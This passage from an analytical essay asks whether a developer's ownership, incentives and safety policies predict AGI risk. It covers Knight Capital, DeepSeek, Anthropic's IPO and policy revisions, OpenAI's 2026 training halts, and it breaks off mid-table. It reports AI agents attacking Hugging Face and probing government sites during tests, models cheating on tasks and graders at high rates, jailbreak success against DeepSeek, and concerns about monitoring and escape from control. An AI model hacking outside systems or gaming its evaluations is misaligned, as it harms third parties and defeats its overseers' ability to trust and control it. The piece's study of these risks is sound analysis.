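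The law already required better controls than Knight had. Since 2011, brokers with direct access to American exchanges have had to block erroneous orders and orders that would take the firm past a preset financial limit. They also have to review these controls regularly, and the chief executive has to certify them every year. Knight's compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't asked what would happen if the router went wrong. The chief executive signed a certificate five months before the failure. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under the rule.

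Knight's managers failed to imagine the danger. Nobody there chose to gamble, so limited liability doesn't explain what happened. An hour of a second technician's time would have cost almost nothing, and even an owner who cared only about profit should have paid for it. The SEC didn't blame haste either, although the exchange's programme had received approval only a month earlier. Knight had been warned the previous October, when a trading desk used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed the problem at that desk but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere. An AGI developer could make the same error by treating each case of strange behaviour as a separate bug.

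The SEC's rule would also do little to contain an AGI. It limits the orders that reach an exchange, so an AGI could break into other firms' computers without triggering any of the required controls, as long as its orders stayed within those limits.

### Firms that trade their own money

Firms that trade for themselves often keep stricter limits than Knight's router had. Knight itself automatically shut down some of one trading group's strategies when their losses reached a set level. Virtu Financial, which trades at high speed and holds most shares only briefly, reported in its 2014 prospectus that it had lost money on one of 1,238 trading days. A firm with that record must be good at noticing small errors and stopping them quickly.

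Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, lost about $4.6 billion in less than four months in 1998, even though many of its partners had most of their own wealth in it. Their models put the chance of so many simultaneous losses at almost zero. Fourteen banks had to contribute about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives had interests closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the 2008 financial crisis than other banks, and found some evidence that they did worse. The executives had not sold their shares beforehand, so they probably didn't see the crisis coming. The prospect of personal losses makes people careful about the risks they recognise, but an AGI's most dangerous faults might be ones that its owners had never considered.

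### DeepSeek, the project that came from a hedge fund

No trading firm is publicly known to be building AGI for its own use. The nearest case is DeepSeek, founded in 2023 by Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer. High-Flyer had already bought thousands of advanced chips, and it announced that its AGI research would be separate from its trading. Press reports in early 2025 put Liang's share of DeepSeek at about 84%. In interviews with the Chinese press in 2023 and 2024, he described AGI as DeepSeek's goal, promised to keep the models open and said he had no immediate plans to raise money.

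These aims differ from the ones people usually worry about in financial projects. DeepSeek is open about its methods, and its founder funded it, so it didn't have to satisfy outside investors. If investors' demands were the main cause of carelessness, DeepSeek should have been one of the more careful developers.

DeepSeek's early safety results were poor. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested several of its models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they trailed American models in both security and performance. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, but other testers reached similar results.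 Researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, and all 50 worked.

DeepSeek's hedge-fund backing is not the most likely explanation for R1's result. In Cisco's comparison, a model from Meta failed 96% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o 86%, while the best model failed 26%. Meta and DeepSeek have very different owners, but both let people download the "weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that R1 was about as safe as GPT-4o without filters, and safer with the filters DeepSeek runs on its own service. Anyone who downloads the weights can use R1 without those filters.

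Open weights are only part of the explanation, because a developer can still test a model before releasing its weights. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model in July 2025, and Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests. He also pointed out that nobody can take weights back after release, which is a reason to be more careful with an open model than with a closed one.

Chinese rules probably had an effect too. Companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public must prevent politically forbidden content, among other harms, and a 2024 technical standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. A company with limited staff will naturally work on the tests it has to pass, which could explain why DeepSeek's models were heavily censored but still easy to misuse.

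DeepSeek also had fewer people and chips than its American rivals, and it was behind them. In April 2026, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* placed a later model about eight months behind the leaders. A developer that is behind can reasonably think that its model adds little danger, because stronger ones are already in use. This reasoning would fail if DeepSeek caught up, or if the stronger models were closed and had much better safeguards.

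DeepSeek is best compared with other Chinese developers, which share most of these conditions but did not come from a hedge fund. Its safety record seems typical of theirs. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave an F for safety to both DeepSeek and Zhipu, which grew out of a university. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a count of 857 model releases, of which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer.

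Those surroundings have begun to change. Thorbecke describes several steps Chinese companies took in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page safety document that included outside evaluations, and Moonshot reduced its latest model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control. The question is serious, but CAISI had tested the open-weight model in April, so a bad result in autumn would have come too late to stop people from downloading it. Zhipu was more cautious in this respect, carrying out security reviews before releasing its weights in stages.

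Thorbecke attributes the change to debate abroad and to pressure from Beijing, whose September policy document added loss of control to its list of AI risks. She also thinks a government obsessed with control has little reason to tolerate machines that might threaten it. If she is right, DeepSeek's caution will depend more on Chinese officials than on Liang's background in finance.

### What investors and suppliers expect

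DeepSeek's free models also pressure companies that do answer to investors. Mills points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which can cost less to run. Both companies also owe their suppliers enormous sums.

*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments higher, at $750 billion, and Mowshowitz puts them at roughly $800 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, while customers can cut their spending quickly. If Anthropic missed one payment, it could default on other agreements and lose access to its computers.

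Minimum payments for computing make delay more expensive. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $12 billion in sales but reduce the computing it needs by $8 billion. The delay costs $4 billion if the company can cancel that computing, and $12 billion if it has to pay anyway. A company that valued the extra tests at $5 billion would run them in the first case and release the model without them in the second, even with the same values and rivals.

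Anthropic isn't yet in such a tight position. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand before its share offering and more than $200 billion after. It could afford to delay a model for months, but a long pause would be hard to afford because it has promised to spend several times that amount.

The share price creates a separate pressure against delaying for safety. Arab News' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion. A disaster that killed everyone would wipe this out, so lowering the chance of one by a percentage point is worth $15 billion to the shareholders. They have some reason to worry. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) reports that Amodei himself puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But if a delay convinced investors that a rival had overtaken Anthropic,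 and its shares fell by 10%, the shareholders would lose $150 billion. On financial grounds, they should accept such a delay only if it lowered the chance of disaster by at least ten percentage points, which few safety tests could be expected to do.

Anthropic acknowledges the conflict in its prospectus, which Mills quotes as warning that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Companies selling shares have to list what might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning doesn't show that Anthropic has cut its testing. The business plan is more revealing. In Mowshowitz's reading, it depends on using AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Investors have therefore paid for progress in an area where losing control of AI is a particular concern.

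OpenAI's commitments are also very large. In November 2025 Altman put them at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though press reports three months later gave a lower spending target of about $600 billion by 2030. OpenAI does not yet have public shareholders. In September 2026 Ma reported that Altman had ruled out a share offering that year, citing safety, and had added that the company felt no pressure to go public. But *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported in June that he was holding out for a higher valuation. Both reasons may be true, but postponing a share sale is weak evidence of caution because OpenAI could keep releasing models at the same speed.

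Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale two months after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that it comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he was not worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic has promised much of the cash to suppliers, which weakens the possible defence that a company with more cash can better afford to wait.

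### Whether a public benefit corporation can resist

An ordinary company's directors are expected to put shareholders' interests first. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against the public interest. Anthropic concedes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this form permits directors to consider the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike this balance. In a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough. People harmed by the company cannot bring such a case unless they own shares.

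Public benefit status is also easy to abandon, so it offers little protection if the people who control the company no longer want it. Elon Musk's xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported the following year. Nobody outside the company seems to have noticed at the time. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which then raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to Ma.

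### Nonprofit control at OpenAI

OpenAI tried a stronger protection in 2019, when it put its business arm under a nonprofit's control and capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Investors can lose no more than their investment, so the chance of unlimited returns encourages them to gamble. A cap weakens that incentive, although one set at 100 times still allows a very large gain.

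The nonprofit's board used its power to dismiss Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid" with it. He returned within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. A planned sale of employees' shares was also at risk. The dispute was not clearly about safety, so it didn't directly test whether the board could stop a dangerous release. But it showed that a board's legal power may have little effect if employees and investors can take the company's value elsewhere.

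OpenAI converted its business arm into a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit now owns about a quarter of the shares and appoints the board. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, a safety committee can halt a release, and directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety. As written, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's, which requires directors to balance safety against those interests. But OpenAI's directors have to decide what counts as a safety question, and the committee is not publicly known to have stopped a model.

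Musk sued over OpenAI's move away from its charitable origins, and a jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also describes a Harvard paper on what can go wrong when a company appoints guardians for its mission. The paper's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. After the brand decided in 2021 to stop selling in Israeli settlements, Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local firm that continued sales there. According to the paper, guardians may hurt investors and still get the opposite of what they wanted. The same could happen to an AI board that blocked a release if the company's engineers left and built the model at a rival.

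### Anthropic's trust and its founders

A trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this as the company's main legal innovation. The trustees have no financial stake, so they lose no money if a release is delayed. But they also have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. To stop a release, they would have to persuade or replace directors, and the board would then have to overrule the executives, by which time the release could already have happened.

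The trust has looked weaker in practice than its four seats on a board of seven suggest. One of those seats was empty in October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on LessWrong. Amodei, as chief executive, would have decided any tied vote. The trust agreement is not public. Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks it is more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The directors it has chosen include a co-founder of Netflix and the head of the drug company Novartis. The Novartis choice is easier to defend on safety grounds, since drug companies routinely spend years testing a product before they may sell it.

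The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, which is a more reliable defence against impatient shareholders. Popular AI points out that issuing more ordinary shares does not reduce that percentage. But it protects the founders' decisions whether or not they are careful. Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes at Meta, which has let him spend more on the AI race than many of his shareholders would like. Meta's shares fell by about 11% in a day in October 2025, after the company raised its spending plans and reported a large tax charge.

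Anthropic has also promised to give independent evaluators access, and Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Karpf objects that the government requires bank supervisors, while evaluators invited by a company may be poorly paid compared with its engineers and may hope to work there. He prefers government enforcement. Enforcement also has limits, since the SEC's rule had applied to Knight Capital for a year when the firm's router failed.

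## Whether safety-focused developers stay careful under pressure

Anthropic and OpenAI both started out promising to serve humanity's interests, which is easy until a company has something dangerous to sell. If a founding purpose makes a developer more careful, the difference should show when caution means losing customers, money or ground to competitors. Anthropic gave up most of its Pentagon business rather than drop two limits on the use of its models. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) describes the company as refusing to bow to pressure. But those limits concern what a customer does with a finished model. The companies' written policies on training and release are a closer test for AGI, because they set out in advance when a developer would hold back.

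### What Anthropic promised and what it changed

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. The policy sorted AI models into safety levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models at the time were at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic listed safeguards for level 3 and promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. It also promised to define level 4 before it trained a model at level 3.

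This promise removed competitive pressure from the decision. In the inequality Δp × L > T + R, a company that keeps the promise treats R as zero, because a rival's progress does not count as a reason to continue training. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have consulted governments first.

Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024, when a footnote to its revised policy let it lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Its reasoning was that its own model would then add little to the total risk. In May 2025 the company did apply level 3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Shortly before, it had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer required protection against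 model theft by some kinds of insider.

The biggest change to Anthropic's safety policy came in February 2026. The company separated the measures it would take whatever others did from those it recommended to the whole industry. It dropped its unconditional promise to stop training. According to Time magazine, it promised instead to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also set public safety goals and promised to publish regular risk reports.

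Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its tests no longer showed clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not passed the laws it had hoped for. The safeguards for the highest levels, such as protecting a model from theft by a major state, looked impossible for one company to achieve. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read a draft and took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing the danger were not keeping up with the models.

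The argument about careless rivals closely resembles Polborn's result, in which a strict player's extra restrictions protect nobody while a looser player is still competing. Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had rivals. By 2026 it knew that they had not followed its example far enough, and keeping the promise would have meant giving up much more. Its leaders had lost confidence that stopping alone would prevent a disaster, though there is no sign that they had come to care less about one. A developer that has lost this confidence may behave much like one that cares less.

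The new promise to delay may also be hard to trigger. Karpf thought in September that Anthropic was winning the race, so the first condition may already hold. The second depends on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders, and as of July 2026 the company rated the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models as low.

### What the policies allow when a rival is careless

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. If OpenAI rates a model High in one of these areas, the model needs safeguards before release, and if the rating is Critical, it also needs them during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate.

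The framework also covers the case where another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own safeguards in the same area, on three conditions:

- It judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim.

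The last condition prevents the endless undercutting in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a system with safeguards rated 3. OpenAI could go down to 4, but not to 2. If the rival had adopted the same rule, it could not respond by going lower, because it would have to stay above 4. But a third company without such a rule could release a system rated 1, and OpenAI could then go down to 2, so the least careful developer determines how low the others can go.

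Another passage in the framework may matter more in practice. When OpenAI's safety advisory group decides whether a release's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already create, and none of the three conditions apply to this. The group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* says that the company's own use of the framework may depend on what comparable developers do. It presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society much less good if only some developers adopted them.

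By early 2026, all three companies' safety policies took their rivals' behaviour into account. One company belongs to a giant advertising business, one began as a nonprofit, and one was founded by people who left OpenAI, partly over safety. Their rules are still similar, which supports the view that competition matters more than the type of developer. Imitation explains some of the similarity, since OpenAI credits Anthropic and Meta for parts of its framework's design.

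### When OpenAI stopped training

Actual halts are stronger evidence of caution than written rules. OpenAI halted some of its work several times in the summer of 2026. In July it disclosed that its models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. In early August it found that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | What it required before resuming |
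|---|---|---|
| July | Research runs in which its newest models could execute code or reach the internet | Tighter controls, checked for each kind of work |
| August | For two weeks, a form of training on the newest models meant for release; for longer, its largest planned run | Stronger security, wider monitoring and more evidence that the models behave as intended |
| September | Training of its latest models | Confidence that it had "additional safeguards" |

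The August entries come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, so the company did confirm the reported pause. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Part of the work on Astra itself also stopped until it could move to more secure systems. (In Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the Associated Press counts the September halt as the second in three months and dates the first to July.)

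OpenAI reports that these halts caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Customers could still use ChatGPT throughout, so the company lost time against its competitors rather than current sales.

OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks while under considerable pressure, at a time when a company that thought only about catching up would not have stopped. In *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) relays that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. OpenAI's revenue had risen to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion, and OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion.

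The slowdown on Astra is good evidence that a written rule can restrain a company. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required the slowdown. OpenAI made the relevant discovery in its own tests, which outsiders could not have seen. But the company did not stop all work on Astra, although the framework calls for a halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could answer that at first it had only failed to rule out the Critical rating, and that it specified stricter controls quickly. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating and described stronger safeguards for release. Outsiders cannot tell whether 25 days was enough.

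The July halt is weaker evidence, because it followed a failure that was already public. 杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted the company had tools that could have detected what the models intended, but did not use them in that test because it had underestimated the models. This was an error of belief, like that of Project B in the earlier example, which shared its rival's values but underestimated the risk. There were also signs of carelessness. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI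 disputes this and says the team remains.

Some readers quoted by 刘 suspected that AI companies might start using safety as an excuse for training runs that were going badly, and pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell the difference. The September halt doesn't settle this. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI decided to abandon the affected run and begin a new one with more safety training. Abandoning the run was a significant sacrifice only if it had been going well, which evaluators with access to the company's records could check.

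Anthropic also slowed some of its work that summer, after its models had reached outside systems without permission during tests. The same newspaper reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused non-essential training. Moving that many engineers off products is a real sacrifice, but pausing "non-essential" training may not be. On the public record, OpenAI gave up more through its halts. It also had the worse incident, and alarm explains its halts at least as well as commitment to its founding purpose does.

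### From the employees' statement to the November essay

While AI companies were deciding how much to slow down on their own, some of their employees asked for a way to coordinate a slowdown. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026 and signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's power to understand or control it. The statement asks the US government to support international work on the technical methods and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI research.

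The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. They said each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They included Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A few weeks later, OpenAI announced its two-week pause.

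In mid-September, Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, explaining that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which convinced him that a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, and he urged every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

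He had seen little point in a pause when others called for one in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the inequality, he thought Δp was small in 2023 and large in 2026. This is a good reason for a careful developer to have raced earlier and to slow down later, but it is also convenient for a company that had spent the intervening years catching up.

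Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

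Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. The others require somebody else to agree.

The replies were unusually friendly. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. He welcomed a federal framework for safety standards but said his company did not have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Elon Musk also agreed that development should slow down, but President Trump did not. Condon reports that after agreeing with Xi Jinping to share information on the dangers of AI, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

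On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Under the accord, a company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an independent outsider check it too, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for ensuring that faults are fixed.

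All four layers could have helped Knight Capital, but none of them limits how fast a company may move. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

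Amodei took up that possibility in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside each company. It would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slow the most advanced development in general. He still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He does not say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion, so his statement falls short of the written conditions for stopping that Saunders recommends.

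### What each company will do alone

| Developer | Has done or promised alone | Depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside the company, regular risk reports | Limits on the pace of development |
| OpenAI | Outside evaluators inside the company, halts when its safeguards fall behind | Shared safety standards; safeguards may drop if a rival's are weaker |
| Google DeepMind | Tests for dangerous abilities | Some of its safeguards |
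| All six signatories of the accord | Four layers of control, voluntarily | Any legal duty |

Most promises that companies make on their own put them at little competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI's halts are the main exception. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

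Safety commitments that demand little of a developer can still spread to its competitors. On 16 November, about two months after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would begin work inside the company. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "race to the top", and distinguishes it from the older argument that careful developers should build AGI before careless ones do. He attributes much of it to recruitment. Anthropic asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

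This mechanism should work best for practices that staff like and that require little sacrifice. It would be much harder to persuade a rival to give up six months of progress to please job applicants. Amodei also concedes that leading by example works better from the front, and that being in front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic thereby draws others into a race towards more powerful AI as well as one towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the acceleration.

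Amodei's claim that Anthropic has made larger sacrifices is hard to check. He writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't.

### Whether the calls to slow down protect the leaders

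Karpf reads Amodei's September plan as a set of proposals that all benefit Anthropic. The company already tests and audits its models, so a law requiring everyone to do the same would cost its competitors more. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the largest companies met White House officials in August and left with a voluntary framework for advanced models, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it.

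A general slowdown could help a leader even if nobody intended it to. Suppose one company is 12 units of capability ahead of another and both advance by two units a month, so the second is six months behind. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the second company is a year behind, and the leader has six more months to sign up customers.

If the rule instead applied only to the most advanced models, the leader would advance by one unit a month while its competitor continued at two, and the competitor would catch up within a year. Amodei's speed limit would work this way. It would restrict the companies that had gone furthest in using AI to improve AI, and Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI this way. Who benefits from any eventual law will depend on its details, which do not exist yet.

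Other evidence also counts against the cynical reading. The November essay, in passages Mowshowitz quotes, opposes weakening companies' liability for harm and would let states pass stricter rules than the federal government's. A company that only wanted protection would usually ask for the opposite. Companies that trail Anthropic have also supported a slowdown, and the July statement's signatories include the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a much smaller developer. But a trailing company has its own reason to want the leader to wait. Amodei may well be sincere and also stand to gain, and the two motives would lead him to different positions only if a rule hurt Anthropic more than its rivals.

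Karpf's doubts about evaluators are harder to answer. He cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too closely connected to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. OpenAI's arrangements for its evaluators include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should make evaluators less likely to go easy on a future employer but don't give them the power to stop a release.

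### How developers compare from the outside

METR's published reviews show at least some independence from the developers it evaluates. Anthropic let METR see an unredacted version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, and METR (2026) reviewed the report in March. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research.

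METR reached a more worrying conclusion in October, when it reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that misaligned models posed little risk of catastrophe as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have shown it if the risk were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

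If METR is right, the main protection against a catastrophe in July was the models' limited capability. That protection weakens as models become more capable, and an AGI would by definition lack it. A developer that relies on it has to improve its safeguards at least as fast as its models, and Amodei fears the industry is failing to do so.

The review is also evidence in Anthropic's favour, because the company showed an outsider material that made it look worse. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *Anthropic Risk Report* about the company's August report, which voluntarily disclosed some alarming facts. Anthropic may look worse because it is open, so METR's findings are little help in judging whether it is more or less careful than xAI or Meta.

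Two other measures cover several developers. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that gave DeepSeek an F in July 2025, published another safety index that December, which graded companies largely on what they disclose and promise. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. A year later, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on their tasks in 25 test scenarios.

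| Developer | Overall safety grade, December 2025 | Model tested by Gray Swan, December 2026 | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | C+ | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | C | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI | D | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | C | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A developer's stated founding purpose is a poor guide to how much its models cheat, even if the table's last row is left out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had founders who talked about the dangers of AGI from the beginning, and their best models cheat far less than Grok, but Musk gave similar reasons for founding xAI. The model from the developer most closely identified with safety also cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI changed its training after the July incident. It announced in August that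 it was doing more to discourage models from exploiting weaknesses in their tasks and graders.

A model's cheating rate depends on its developer's skill as well as its developer's caution. A model that detects it is being tested may also behave better than it would elsewhere. All the companies in the table signed the White House Accord, but their models' cheating rates ranged from under 1% to over 60%, so signing it predicts very little about how a company's models behave.

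Google's two results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a developer's type predicts its safety. They differ by about 55 percentage points, more than the gap between OpenAI's model and xAI's, even though both models came from a company with the same owners, safety framework and stated purpose. Testing only one of them would have placed Google either close to Anthropic (Gemini 4 Neon) or behind xAI (Gemini 3.8 Flash).

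Two differences between the models could explain this. The Flash model has an earlier version number, so Google may have learned how to reduce cheating between the two. Flash is also Google's name for its faster and cheaper models, so the company may have spent less effort on this one. If so, the same developer was careful with the model it valued more and lax with the other. That would be mildly reassuring if the first AGI were a flagship product, and less so if it were an internal research tool that no customer ever saw.

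One or two models per developer are too few to separate these explanations. Gray Swan could separate them by testing several models of similar size and age from each company. If models from the same company cheated at similar rates, the developer's identity would be a useful predictor. If they still differed by 50 points, it would be more informative to ask how a company trained and tested the system it was about to release.

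## How reduced caution changes the chance of a serious mistake

How a developer trains and tests its system determines how dangerous that system is at release. Whether the first AGI causes a disaster also depends on who finishes first, and on whether anybody can catch a fault and undo it in time. For each developer, the three chances multiply:

chance of finishing first × chance of a dangerous fault at release × chance that nobody corrects the fault in time

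Adding up the results for all the developers gives the overall chance of a serious mistake.

A developer may accept the chance of a fault knowingly or overlook it. Suppose it estimates a 5% chance from its tests and releases anyway, but the tests missed another ten percentage points, so the real chance is 15%. A heavier penalty might deter the developer from accepting the known 5%, but only better tests or outside reviewers would reveal the rest. Competition can increase both parts, because a hurried developer tolerates more danger and has less time to look for it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sorts AI disasters partly by whether the developers knew of the danger. It also describes a dangerous system for which no single team is responsible, because several groups failed to consider the combined effect of what each had built.

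### When the type of developer matters

Suppose three developers are competing and nobody can correct a fault after release. The most careful developer's AGI would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the moderately careful one's 15%, and the least careful one's 25%.

| Situation | Risk from each AGI | Chance of finishing first | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
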